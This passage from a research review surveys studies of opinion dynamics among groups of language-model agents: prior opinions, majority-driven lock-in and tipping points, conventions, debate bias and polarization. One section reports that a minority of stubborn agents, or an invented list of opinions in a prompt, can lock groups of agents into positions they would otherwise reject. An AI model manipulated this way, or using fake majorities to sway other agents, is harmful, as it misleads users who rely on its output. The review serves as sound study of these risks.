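Brockers and colleagues also measured the model's prior opinion directly by asking a copy that had been assigned no opinion. When pairs converged, their shared position was usually close to this prior opinion. The shared position was near the scientific consensus on questions that had one, and near neutral on matters of taste.

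The best evidence that the pull comes from training is an experiment that changed the training. Researchers trained five further versions of the model Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, each on messages expressing one of the five levels of opinion. The position agents drifted to shifted accordingly, and only the version trained on strongly opposed messages drifted to a negative position. The experiment covered one model and one topic, but in it the researchers set the prior themselves instead of inferring it from the outcome.

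Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, tried to avoid prior knowledge by choosing a puzzle with no accepted answer, whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Each group consisted of 140 copies of Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, with opinions spread evenly over a seven-point scale. At each step one agent argued for its opinion, and another accepted, rejected or ignored the argument and moved its own opinion by at most one point. Some groups discussed the claim that the ship stays the same and others the claim that it becomes different.

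Mistral groups ended up agreeing with both claims, which contradict each other, so this reflects a habit of agreeing rather than a view about ships. The Llama results are harder to interpret. The February 2025 preprint reports that Llama groups also agreed with both claims. In a revised manuscript, Cau and colleagues averaged ten runs and found that Llama groups mildly disagreed that the ship becomes different, as one would expect if the model already leaned towards "same".

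Cau and Pansanella's *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), published in *EPJ Data Science*, reports that agents were more likely to accept an argument if its author agreed with the statement under discussion more than they did. The preprint had called the agents sycophantic, but the journal version rejects that description, since an agent that conformed blindly would accept arguments of every kind. The pattern also differs from bounded confidence, in which an agent accepts only arguments close to its own opinion, on either side. Selective agreement is still a form of peer influence, because an agent changes its opinion only after hearing a peer, but the model's leaning determines which peers persuade it.

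### Meeting in the middle

*On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) found another leaning, towards compromise. Groups of 18 agents discussed whether an item should receive full, partial or no funding. Over 90 rounds, random pairs read each other's opinions and restated their own. When the item had the neutral name "Thing A" and 16 of the 18 agents began in favour of full funding, only 7 per cent of Llama 3 70B agents still favoured it at the end, and 93 per cent favoured partial funding. Averaging the initial opinions would have left the group close to full funding.

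The drift to the middle doesn't require a prior opinion about Thing A. "Partial" covers every amount between nothing and everything, so two agents that start with different amounts and split the difference always end up at "partial". Agents that already agreed kept their position, whereas a constant pull toward the middle would have moved them too. So the group ended up in the middle because its agents followed a rule for settling disagreements.

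Some groups moved to no funding instead of a compromise. Mistral-7B agents that started from the same majority for full funding ended with 96 per cent giving none, mostly because they declined to name an amount and kept declining. The result also depended on the item being funded. When it was "destructive bombs", 83 per cent of the Llama agents that started from the same majority ended up giving nothing, but when they started from equal thirds, 66 per cent settled on partial funding. Cisneros-Velarde interprets this as a conflict between ethical caution and a tendency to seek balance, both results of training.

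### Telling a prior opinion from peer influence

Three changes to an experiment can separate these explanations, because each explanation predicts something different:

| Change | Prior opinion on the topic | Habit of agreeing | Influence of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate the statement | The group reverses its answer and keeps its view | The group agrees with both versions | The group follows its starting majority |
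| Reverse the starting majority | The group ends in the same place | The group still ends in agreement | The end point reverses |
| Remove the peers | Agents drift to the same place anyway | Agents drift to agreement anyway | Agents stay where they started |

No single change to an experiment is enough to identify a model's prior opinion. Reversing the majority alone cannot distinguish a prior opinion from a habit of agreeing, because the end point stays the same in both cases. Mistral's answers about the ship looked like a prior opinion until Cau and colleagues negated the claim.

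The preprint on the ship also reports groups in which every agent started out disagreeing: 101 strongly, 20 moderately and 19 mildly. Mistral groups still reached agreement with both versions of the claim. They cannot have done so only by moving towards one another's opinions, because no agent started above "mildly disagree". Llama groups kept disagreeing with both versions, so their starting opinions outweighed both a view about ships and any habit of agreeing.

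The most direct way to test for the pull of a model's prior is to remove the peers, but this is the test that studies of opinion most often omit. In the control condition of the GPT-4o experiment, agents reconsider their answers to exam questions alone. For opinions, the same test would assign each agent a starting stance, have it write as many posts as it would in a discussion, and show it nothing from the others. Brockers and colleagues asked a fresh copy of the model for its opinion, which identifies the prior but does not show how quickly an agent with an assigned opinion would return to that prior without peers.

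The comparison should also cover more than the average. In the three-agent example, a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the peers had no effect, and one who looked only at the shrinking gap would attribute all of the agreement to them.

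## Tipping points and lock-in when agents follow the majority

When agents average one another's opinions and share a prior opinion, the prior eventually determines where the group ends up, unless the agents are stubborn. But when each agent must choose between two options and tends to choose the more popular one, a large enough majority can keep the group in a position that the same agents would have rejected if they had started evenly split. The group is then *locked in*. Physicists call such a position *metastable* because it lasts a long time even though the system favours another.

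### How a majority sustains itself

Suppose that each of $N$ agents supports opinion A or opinion B, and that $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of supporters. The group's collective opinion is

$$m = \frac{N_A - N_B}{N}$$

It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly split. If 90 per cent support B, it is −0.8. One agent at a time sees what the others support and chooses again. Its probability of choosing A is

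$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)\big]$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The *majority force* $\beta$ sets how sharply the agent's choice follows the majority. At $\beta = 0$ the agent is equally likely to choose A or B, whatever the others support. The *bias* $h$ is the agent's own leaning, positive if it leans towards A. It is on the same scale as $m$, so a majority of $m = -h$ cancels it. For example, an agent with $h = 0.2$ is undecided when $m = -0.2$, that is, when 60 per cent of the others support B. If its majority force is 2, it chooses A 69 per cent of the time in an evenly split group and 8 per cent of the time when 90 per cent of the others support B.

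Since a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average new choice is $P - (1 - P)$, which equals $\tanh(\beta(m+h))$. The group stops moving, on average, when the new choices reproduce its current opinion:

$$m = \tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)$$

For $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$ this equation has three solutions, at about 0.98, −0.43 and −0.87. A group near 0.98 or −0.87 returns there after a small disturbance. The solution at −0.43 is a *tipping point*. A group that starts above it moves to 0.98, and one that starts below it moves to −0.87. In a group of 50 agents, the tipping point is at about 36 supporters of B. If 45 agents initially support B, the group settles with about 47 supporting B, although every agent leans towards A. The near-unanimity shows which side of the tipping point the group started on, but it is weak evidence of what its members would choose in an evenly split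 group.

A stronger leaning removes the trap. As $h$ grows, the solutions at −0.43 and −0.87 move towards each other, merge and disappear. When they merge, the curve $\tanh(\beta(m+h))$ just touches the straight line $m$, so its slope there is 1. The slope at a solution is $\beta(1-m^2)$, which gives $m^2 = 1 - 1/\beta$. Putting the negative root back into the equation gives the boundary of lock-in:

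$$h_c(\beta) = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\operatorname{arctanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

A group can be locked in only if $\beta$ is above 1 and its leaning, in either direction, is smaller than $h_c$. For $\beta = 2$ the boundary is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. Two groups on either side of it, both starting with 95 per cent support for B, develop like this if all agents choose again in every round and chance plays no part:

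| Round | $h = 0.2$ | $h = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.89 | −0.83 |
| 5 | −0.87 | −0.68 |
| 10 | −0.87 | −0.27 |
| 12 | −0.87 | 0.62 |
| Eventually | −0.87 | 0.99 |

The group with $h = 0.3$ still has 80 per cent support for B after seven rounds and then changes sides within a few more. In a short experiment, this slow return could easily look like lock-in.

In real groups, chance eventually carries even a locked-in group past its tipping point. If five agents follow the rule with $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$ and all start on B, each will answer about 17 times, on average, before the majority changes sides. The wait grows roughly exponentially with group size. But most debates last only two or three rounds, so even five agents would usually finish on the side where they started.

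*Network Topology Does Not Matter* argues that starting opinions become irrelevant in the long run, but it assumes the same small push at every exchange, whatever the group's current opinion. Under the majority rule, the push is $\tanh(\beta(m+h)) - m$, which changes direction at the tipping point. Starting opinions therefore matter if the push depends strongly enough on the current majority, and researchers have to measure whether it does.

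### Nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, took these measurements on nine models. Seven were open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The other two were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. The 100 pairs of opinions ranged from "gun control" against "gun rights" to pizza against pasta. At each step, one of 50 agents saw a shuffled list of the other agents, under random names, and the opinion each supported. It then replied with the opinion it wanted to support. The prompt did not include the agent's own current opinion, any reasons or any memory of earlier steps.

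The share of agents choosing the first opinion closely followed the S-shaped rule for almost all combinations of model and topic. Two numbers, $\beta$ and $h$, therefore summarise how a model responds to any majority on a given topic.

Lock-in depends on both the model and the topic. The clearest example came from Gemma 3 27B and the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split consistently moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended with each position, and when 45 did, nearly all runs ended with biological sex classification. But groups of the same model always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however large the opposing majority, and groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents always returned to self-identification.

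More than 60 per cent of the pairs fell in the lock-in region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the region's boundary on 20 random pairs per model, starting ten groups for each pair with 95 per cent of the agents against the model's leaning. The calculated boundary separated the pairs whose groups kept that majority from those whose groups returned to the model's leaning. This is good evidence for the theory, because the boundary was calculated from single replies to a list and tested on whole groups.

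The percentages are less general than the S-shaped rule. The shape held at sampling temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, in groups of 20 to 500 and with five wordings of the prompt. But changing the wording could shift $\beta$ and $h$ enough to move a pair into or out of the lock-in region. The share of 60 per cent therefore describes Gemini with this prompt and may not hold with others.

Leaving out the agent's own opinion may also matter, since Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers far less often in Ni and Zou's test when it could see its first answer. Agents that see their own answers might therefore resist a hostile majority for longer, but once they give in, seeing their new answer could also keep them from switching back.

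### Pressure that lasts after it has gone

Outsiders can create a lopsided majority in a group that didn't start with one. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which always supported biological sex classification, to 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The ordinary agents adopted that opinion and kept it after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. In a test on renewable energy, the ordinary agents shifted only while 225 stubborn agents were present.

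A system shows *hysteresis* when its state depends on its history, as when a magnet stays magnetised after the outside field has gone. To measure it, the researchers started with 30 stubborn agents for B, replaced them step by step with 30 for A, and then reversed the process. The ordinary agents changed sides at different points in the two directions. Between those points, two groups with the same members and the same number of stubborn agents on each side could hold opposite opinions.

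The number of stubborn agents needed follows from the same equation. Let $z$ be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let $s$ be 1 if they support A and −1 if they support B. An ordinary agent now sees the opinion of the combined group, $M$, so the equation becomes

$$m = \tanh\big(\beta(M+h)\big), \qquad M = \frac{m + z s}{1+z}$$

The group tips when the solution it occupies disappears. With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$, moving 50 ordinary agents from A to B takes a $z$ of about 0.40, or 20 stubborn agents. Moving them back takes a $z$ of about 0.04, or two or three stubborn agents, because the ordinary agents lean toward A. Across models and topics, the tipping points that De Marzo and colleagues observed clustered around the values their theory predicted.

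The abstract describes the manipulators as "small numbers", which fits only some of the cases. For certain pairs, fewer than 10 per cent adversarial agents were enough. The 35 in the main demonstration made up 41 per cent of the combined group, though fewer might have worked. De Marzo and colleagues also note that an agent responds to the opinions it sees, not to the true membership. A few accounts that post a lot could look like a majority, as could an invented list in a prompt.

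*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for factual claims. Populations of agents adopted claims as pressure rose and kept them when it was removed. In Mistral agents, the gap between the path as pressure rose and the path as it was removed was 0 for a plausible claim, 0.159 for a borderline one and 0.248 for an implausible one. An implausible claim was harder to establish but no easier to dislodge once agents had adopted it.

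### Conventions and committed minorities

The agents in these experiments saw everyone's opinion. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) instead studied agents that saw only the choices of their own recent partners. In each *naming game*, two agents picked at random from a population of 24 each chose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent's prompt listed its last five games and did not mention a wider population. Populations of Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each settled on a single letter, although agents were rewarded only for matching their current partner.

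The populations chose some letters more often than others, although every letter was equally good. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B agents had no significant preference in their first game. After a match, they nearly always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. By the third game, however, they chose M 56 per cent of the time. One cause was that they responded differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. After two mismatches, an agent that had tried M and then Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each match on M then made later matches on M more likely.

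Ashery and colleagues next gave every agent a history containing only one letter and added a *committed minority* that always played the other. Above a certain size, the minority converted everyone. Mathematical models predict a threshold between 10 and 40 per cent of the population, and an experiment with people supported 25 per cent. Among the language models, the threshold ranged from 2 per cent (one agent out of 48) in Llama 3 70B populations to 67 per cent (a majority) in Llama 2 70B populations. Overturning the letter the population liked less took fewer committed agents, and Llama 3.1 70B populations abandoned that letter without any.

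These populations were not making a mistake, because the goal of the game is to match the next partner. The experiment therefore shows how stable a convention is, not how readily agents give up a view they have reasons to hold. An agent also loses nothing by changing its letter if the others change too.

### What happens as groups grow

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game to show how the number of agents affects the outcome. Agents chose between two words with social meaning, such as "straight" and "gay". With a memory of five games, there are 1,365 possible histories, so the researchers measured each model's word probabilities for every history and used these probabilities to simulate populations. They tested QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on eleven pairs of words.

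Interaction could strengthen or reverse agents' initial preferences, or create preferences where they had none, so testing only one agent's first choice would have missed these effects. Llama agents preferred "straight" in their first game, but populations of six or more favoured "gay". For "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same initial preference, yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his".

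Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African" at the start, and the share of populations that settled on "African" rose with their size:

| Agents | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few early matches decide the result in a small population, but in a large one such accidents cancel out and slight asymmetries in the agents' responses determine the result. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *Indirect tipping* (2026) compared groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 Qwen agents and found that committed minorities also have more predictable effects in larger populations.

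Flint and colleagues calculated that, for most combinations, consensus on the less favoured word was either unstable or stable but hard to reach from a fresh start. If it is stable, a large population that already agrees on that word will keep it. The outcome in large groups is therefore certain when they start with empty memories, but not when they have inherited a convention.

Larger groups had more difficulty agreeing in an earlier study where each agent read everyone's opinion. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, introduced the majority force $\beta$ for agents with no leaning and found that for most models it fell as groups grew. A group of $N$ agents needs $\beta$ above roughly $(\ln N)/2$ to agree fully, because each agent in a unanimous group still dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, and above this threshold fewer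 than one agent is expected to dissent. By this measure, full agreement became unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

The 2026 study of opinion pairs found that the majority force was stable or slightly higher in larger groups, while the bias tended to shrink. The effect of group size on $\beta$ is still unclear, because the two studies used different models and the later one checked only three of them. The question is different in the naming game, where an agent's prompt contains five games regardless of population size.

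### Debate at low temperature

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts the equation to standard debates, in which a few agents all answer at once:

$$m(t+1) = \tanh\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\big(\lambda \bar z\, m(t) + h\big)\right] + \eta(t)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the pull of each peer, $\bar z$ is the number of peers whose answers an agent reads, $h$ combines all the agent's leanings, $T$ is the sampling temperature, and $\eta$ is chance variation of about $1/\sqrt{\bar z}$. Since $\lambda \bar z / T$ corresponds to $\beta$, the theory predicts that a slight leaning can grow into a consensus once $\lambda \bar z / T$ exceeds about 1. The change is abrupt in a very large group, but chance variation makes it gradual among the three to ten agents of a typical debate.

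Okawa had models choose between the letters O and I, or decide whether Jane or John should take a task, while artificially raising the score of one answer. At low temperatures, even a small increase made groups of GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.1 405B almost unanimous. At high temperatures, the same increase had much less effect. Groups whose members read fewer of the others' answers also reached weaker consensus.

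Two further tasks were closer to practical uses, with seven rounds of debate each. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each invested 10,000 dollars, and the bias was the share they put into American assets. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged 148 pairs of answers written by those two models, and the bias was a preference for their own model's answers. At a temperature of 0.1, the agents reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds. At temperatures of 0.8 and 1.4, they were less biased, the investors earned higher returns, and the judges agreed more with human graders.

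It is less certain that conformity caused the bias, because copies of a model run at a low temperature give nearly the same answers from the start. Okawa's estimates of conformity on the Jane-or-John task were negative for the GPT models, meaning these agents moved slightly away from the majority. If that also holds in the investment task, the agents' shared leaning would explain their consensus better than conformity does. The study has no control in which agents revise their answers alone.

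The role of temperature is also uncertain. De Marzo and colleagues found almost no difference between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5 in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, although $\beta$ would be five times as high at 0.1 if temperature were simply the noise in the equation. The formula probably describes the direction of the effect better than its size, at least for some models.

Mixed groups responded less to an artificial push, as the theory predicts, because averaging different response curves gives a flatter one. Groups of three copies of the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3) ended with a collective opinion between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the push, while groups with one of each stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Okawa also mixed agents with different temperatures, but the evidence that this helps is weak because the differences are small and could be due to chance. In the investment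 task, the bias fell from 0.918 to 0.898, with margins of error of about 0.01, and the return rose from 1.52 to 1.61, with margins of about 0.11.

### From aligned agents to an aligned group

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that "individual-level alignment provides no guarantee of collective safety". *Alignment* here means that a model's behaviour matches the values its developers intended. Their argument has four premises:

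1. Each agent favours position A when tested by itself.
2. In a group, its choice also depends on how many others support A.
3. For many models and topics, this dependence is strong enough, and the leaning towards A weak enough, for a large majority for B to sustain itself.
4. Something, such as a temporary set of stubborn agents, can create that majority.

A group of agents who each favour A can therefore support B for a long time. Experiments support the claim that a majority can sustain itself, but the other steps in the argument are more open to question.

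De Marzo and colleagues estimated each agent's leaning from its replies to lists of other agents' opinions, not from answers it gave alone. In the naming game, Llama agents preferred one word by themselves and another in groups, so a leaning measured in a group may not match what a developer sees when testing a single agent.

The prompt used by De Marzo and colleagues gave no reasons for either opinion and asked only for a choice, so the agents had very little to go on except how many others held each opinion. When GPT-4o agents in the study by Hao and colleagues also read their peers' reasons, they changed their answers more often, in both directions, so it is hard to guess whether discussion would make lock-in weaker or stronger. The majority might also have had less influence if De Marzo and colleagues had told the agents that the choice had consequences.

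Binary choices make lock-in easier to produce. Agents cannot choose a compromise, and the experimenters kept counting an agent as a supporter of its old position if its reply matched neither option. In the funding experiment by Cisneros-Velarde, where agents could choose a middle option, groups of Llama 3 70B agents moved away from a large majority for full funding and settled on partial funding.

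The most important limit is that De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it supports the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even split. Few of the 100 pairs have an answer that everyone would accept as right, and none is a request for help with something harmful. Flint and colleagues state that their similar notion is internal to the group and does not correspond to misalignment with human values. The mechanism works the same way for good and bad positions, so if a model leans towards a false claim, a majority for the truth could keep its copies supporting the truth.

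Within this model, however, a strong enough leaning in each agent does align the group. The boundary $h_c$ rises with the majority force, from 0.27 at $\beta = 2$ to 0.54 at $\beta = 4$, but never reaches 1. An agent with a leaning above 1 chooses A more often than not even when every other agent supports B, so a group of such agents cannot be locked into B. Gemma 3 27B's leaning on renewable energy was this strong, or close to it.

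Developers could check for this without running a group, since both $\beta$ and $h$ come from showing one agent a list of invented opinions. Flint and colleagues likewise predicted the behavior of whole populations from a single agent's replies to every possible history. Both studies give good reason to distrust tests in which an agent sees no peers, but not all tests of single agents. Such a test would have to use the prompts the agents will actually receive, because prompt wording changes the results.

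## Polarization and echo chambers

Some groups of agents get stuck on a shared wrong position, while others split into opposing camps that persist as the agents keep talking. Researchers call this split *polarization*, but reports of polarization among agents may describe any of three findings.

### Three meanings of polarization

Suppose ten agents discuss banning cars from a town centre, and each has an opinion rated from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly for).

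- *Division into camps*: five agents end at −2 and five at 2.
- *Group polarization*: all ten start at 1 and end at 2. The discussion has pushed the whole group further in the direction it already leaned.
- *Echo chamber*: each agent hears mostly from agents that share its opinion. This describes who hears whom, and it may or may not change anyone's opinion.

Division into opposing groups, movement towards extreme stances, and echo chambers can each occur without the others. Five supporters and five opponents who all hear one another are divided but not in echo chambers. If ten supporters talk only among themselves, they are in an echo chamber even though they all agree. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) uses "polarization" in two senses. It introduces the word as a clash between groups with extreme stances, but then uses it for agents becoming biased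 towards extreme stances, which can also happen in a united group.

Some measures blur the difference too. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, define the level of polarization as the average distance from neutral,

$$s = \sum_{k=-2}^{2} |k|\, f_k$$

where $f_k$ is the share of agents with opinion $k$. For the town-centre group it gives these values:

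| Final opinions | Average distance from neutral | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Five at −2, five at 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All ten at 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All ten at 1 | 1 | 0 |

A group split between two opposite extremes and a group united at one extreme can have the same average distance from neutral, so the average has to be read together with the spread of opinions. Echo chambers depend on the connections between agents, which neither number measures. A common measure of these connections is the *E–I index*, $(E-I)/(E+I)$, where $E$ counts the ties between agents of different groups and $I$ the ties within groups. It runs from −1, if all ties are within groups, to 1, if all are between groups.

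In bounded-confidence models, camps form because agents ignore opinions too far from their own. When language-model agents split into camps, the cause may be the network connecting them, the personas the experimenters assigned, or an instruction to favour views that agree with their own, as in Chuang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 groups.

### How separate the camps have to be

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, varied only the network and the sizes of the two opposing camps. Groups of 100 agents, most of them running on Llama 3.1, debated the claim that a rebuilt ship is still the same ship. On a seven-point scale, some agents started at strong agreement and the rest at strong disagreement. At each step, every agent debated with one of its neighbours and moved one point towards the neighbour's opinion if it accepted the argument, or one point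 away if it rejected it.

The researchers built the networks one agent at a time. A new agent $j$ linked to an existing agent $i$ with probability

$$\Pi_{ij} = \frac{h_{ij}\,k_i}{\sum_l h_{lj}\,k_l}$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of links agent $i$ already has, and $h_{ij}$ is $h$ if the two agents are in the same camp and $1-h$ if they are not. The parameter $h$ sets the *homophily*, the tendency to connect with similar agents. At $h=0$ agents link only to the other camp, at 0.5 they have no preference, at 0.75 they favour their own camp three to one, and at 1 they link only within it.

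Groups that started as two equal camps came to agree with the claim at every level of homophily up to 0.75, typically within 20 to 40 steps, though higher homophily slowed the change. The camps persisted only at $h = 1$, where the network was fully separated. When 90 agents agreed at the start, the ten dissenters switched even faster, except at $h = 1$.

The agents started at the two extremes, so the network did not create the two camps, and it kept them apart only when it cut almost all contact between them. The debate rules also helped preserve the camps, because a debate ended without any change as soon as the neighbour accepted the agent's opening argument, and agents that already agree will usually accept each other's arguments.

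The groups behaved differently when most agents started out disagreeing. When 70 agents initially disagreed and 30 agreed, the disagreeing camp stayed dominant but did not win over everyone. When 90 initially disagreed, that camp dominated at every level of homophily.

Cau and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to *agreement drift*, which resembles the selective agreement in the earlier ship experiments. When agents with opposing views debate, they are more likely to move towards endorsing the statement than rejecting it, whichever camp is larger. Drift can spread through a group only if the camps meet often enough, which would explain why separation and a large disagreeing majority both stopped it.

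However, the experiment did not include a negated version of the statement, so it can't distinguish a habit of agreeing from a view about the ship.

When agents were told how opinions were distributed among their neighbours, the equal camps stopped at "agree" instead of going on to "strongly agree", and groups with 70 disagreeing agents mostly moved to the positive side, except at complete homophily. The number of supporters an agent can see therefore matters, as well as whom it debates with.

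The conclusions about other models are less secure. In an earlier version of their paper, Cau and colleagues ran each combination once and found that Gemma 3 agents drifted towards agreement even more strongly than Llama agents. A revised manuscript with repeated runs describes Gemma agents as largely static unless they are told their neighbours' opinions. The repeated runs still used a single network for each level of homophily, so they can't show how much the results depend on that network.

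### Agents that choose their own contacts

Piao and colleagues simulated 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents discussing party allegiance, gun control or an abortion ban in a network that could change. The agents had no biographies, only an opinion from −2 to 2. At the start, 40% were neutral and few held extreme opinions. In each round, an agent wrote down reasons for its opinion, chose either a contact or a random new agent to talk to, and tried to persuade that agent. Agents then revised their opinions after reading the messages they had received, and could drop a contact.

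The share of neutral agents fell from 40 per cent to 22.5 per cent on party allegiance, 5.1 per cent on abortion and 0.4 per cent on gun control, and the other agents split into left-leaning and right-leaning camps. By the end, between 48.5 and 88.3 per cent of interactions were between agents in the same camp. The prompts did not ask agents to prefer their own side.

When the researchers replaced the changing network with a random or fixed one, a single camp dominated. This shows that the two camps depended on the agents' freedom to choose their contacts. The result fits the ship experiment, where mixing the camps usually led to agreement.

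The model's own leaning affected the balance between the camps. In a separate test, Piao and colleagues paired agents that shared an opinion and had one try to persuade the other of it. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right. The researchers then told agents to check that their messages and new opinions were consistent with their current position and to rewrite any that were not. Groups given this instruction still split, but into camps of similar size.

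Piao and colleagues conclude that the polarization comes from interaction, not from the model's bias. The results with the changed network support a role for interaction. But the instruction to stay consistent makes agents more stubborn, and without it the left-leaning camp was larger, so the balanced division that resembles human politics depended partly on the prompt.

Once the camps had formed, removing the echo chamber did little to reunite them. The researchers tried five changes on a divided group from step 35 to step 40, some to the network and some to the agents' instructions. The changes reduced contact within camps by 2.6 to 100 per cent, but the largest reduction in average distance from neutral was 11.8 per cent, from telling agents to be open to diverse opinions. The random network might have had more effect over a run longer than five steps.

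In the same study, instructing more of the agents to seek out agreeing views, or to interpret messages in line with their own opinions, increased polarization. This shows that the agents follow such instructions, but it is weaker evidence that they have these human biases without being instructed to show them.

Showing agents more posts by similar agents can have a comparable effect even if the network stays fixed. *Decoding Echo Chambers* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, found that this increased both polarization and agreement between neighbours. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) repeated the simulation and got the same general trends but different numbers. Running the original code also gave different numbers from the published ones. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

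### A neutral agent between two camps

Neutral agents became rare in most of the Piao simulations. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how a single neutral agent responds to two opposing sides. It covers 2,600 debates on universal basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and the gender pay gap. Debaters from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families argued for or against a proposal, with instructions not to change position. After each of three turns, a neutral GPT-4o moderator named the most persuasive debater it agreed with.

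Choi and colleagues report that the neutral agent tended to join the side with more debaters and the side with the more capable model, meaning the larger or newer model from the same company. The table averages results from debates where the favoured side argued for the proposal and debates where it argued against, which removes most of the effect of GPT-4o's own leaning. The last column shows how often the neutral agent would have joined the favoured side if it had picked a debater at random.

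| Favoured side | Neutral agent sided with it | Random choice of debater |
|---|---|---|
| Two debaters against one, equally capable | 62–65% | 67% |
| One more capable debater against one less capable | 67% | 50% |
| Two more capable debaters against one less capable | 79% | 67% |
| One more capable debater against two less capable | 62% | 33% |

The apparent majority effect is no larger than chance would produce. An agent that must name one debater will name someone from the larger side more often because that side has more debaters. Choi and colleagues also found that the larger side's share rose as the ratio went from 2:1 to 8:1, but random choice would also raise it, to 89 per cent at 8:1.

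Capability did have an effect, since a lone stronger debater won far more often than expected from the number of debaters on each side, but most of that effect came from one pairing. In one-against-one debates, the neutral agent sided with Qwen2.5-7B over Qwen2.5-3B about 83 per cent of the time, but with the stronger model only 57 to 63 per cent of the time in the other three pairings. Choi and colleagues note that the smallest models argued poorly.

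The neutral agent also had to choose a side in the debates. In an earlier test, GPT-4o read short statements for and against each proposal and could give no preference, which it did between 19 and 55 per cent of the time. It favoured equal-pay laws by 80 per cent to 1 and opposed the death penalty by 38 per cent to 7. Some of the opposing statements were mild, so these figures partly reflect the wording. The debates therefore show which arguments an agent prefers when it has to choose, but they provide little evidence about whether undecided agents would join a camp on their own.

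The paper also claims to have observed group polarization, but its evidence is an example from a debate with eight debaters against one. The positions shifted across successive speakers, from favoring a balance between elite and public education to calling for an end to elite schools. The speakers were different agents, so the example doesn't show that any agent became more extreme.

### Simulated social media

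In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 GPT-4o-mini agents with personas from an American election survey, including age, religion, party and ideology. Over 10,000 steps, agents could post about news, repost or follow one another. Each read ten posts at a time, half from accounts it followed and half from popular accounts it did not follow.

Across five runs, the average E–I index was −0.84, so about 92 per cent of follows stayed within a political group. The top 10 per cent of accounts received 75 to 80 per cent of follows. More partisan accounts had slightly more followers (correlation 0.11).

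The study measures who follows whom but does not track changes in opinion. It therefore shows an echo chamber based on party differences that the researchers wrote into the personas, but it does not show agents becoming more divided.

Larooij and Törnberg tested six changes to the platform. Hiding users' biographies when agents decided whom to follow made little difference, perhaps because agents could still infer a user's politics from its posts. Showing more posts from the other party also had little effect. Prioritising posts that scored high on reasoning and empathy raised the index only to −0.74, so about 87 per cent of follows were still between members of the same group.

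Showing unfamiliar posts chronologically instead of by popularity reduced the largest follower count from about 203 to 56, but it left the division between parties unchanged and strengthened the link between partisanship and attention. This supports the researchers' argument that popularity ranking did not cause the party divisions. None of the six changes removed party and ideology from the personas, though removing them would be the most direct test of where the divisions came from.

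### Platforms whose users are agents

One team runs each simulation for a limited number of steps, but agents also post on public platforms. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy analysed seven million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents over a year on Chirper.ai, a social network for language-model agents. They found homophily and social influence, as in human networks.

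It is difficult to tell from records of a live platform whether connected agents are similar because they chose similar contacts or because they influenced one another. They may also run on the same model or have similar instructions, in which case they would write similar posts without any contact.

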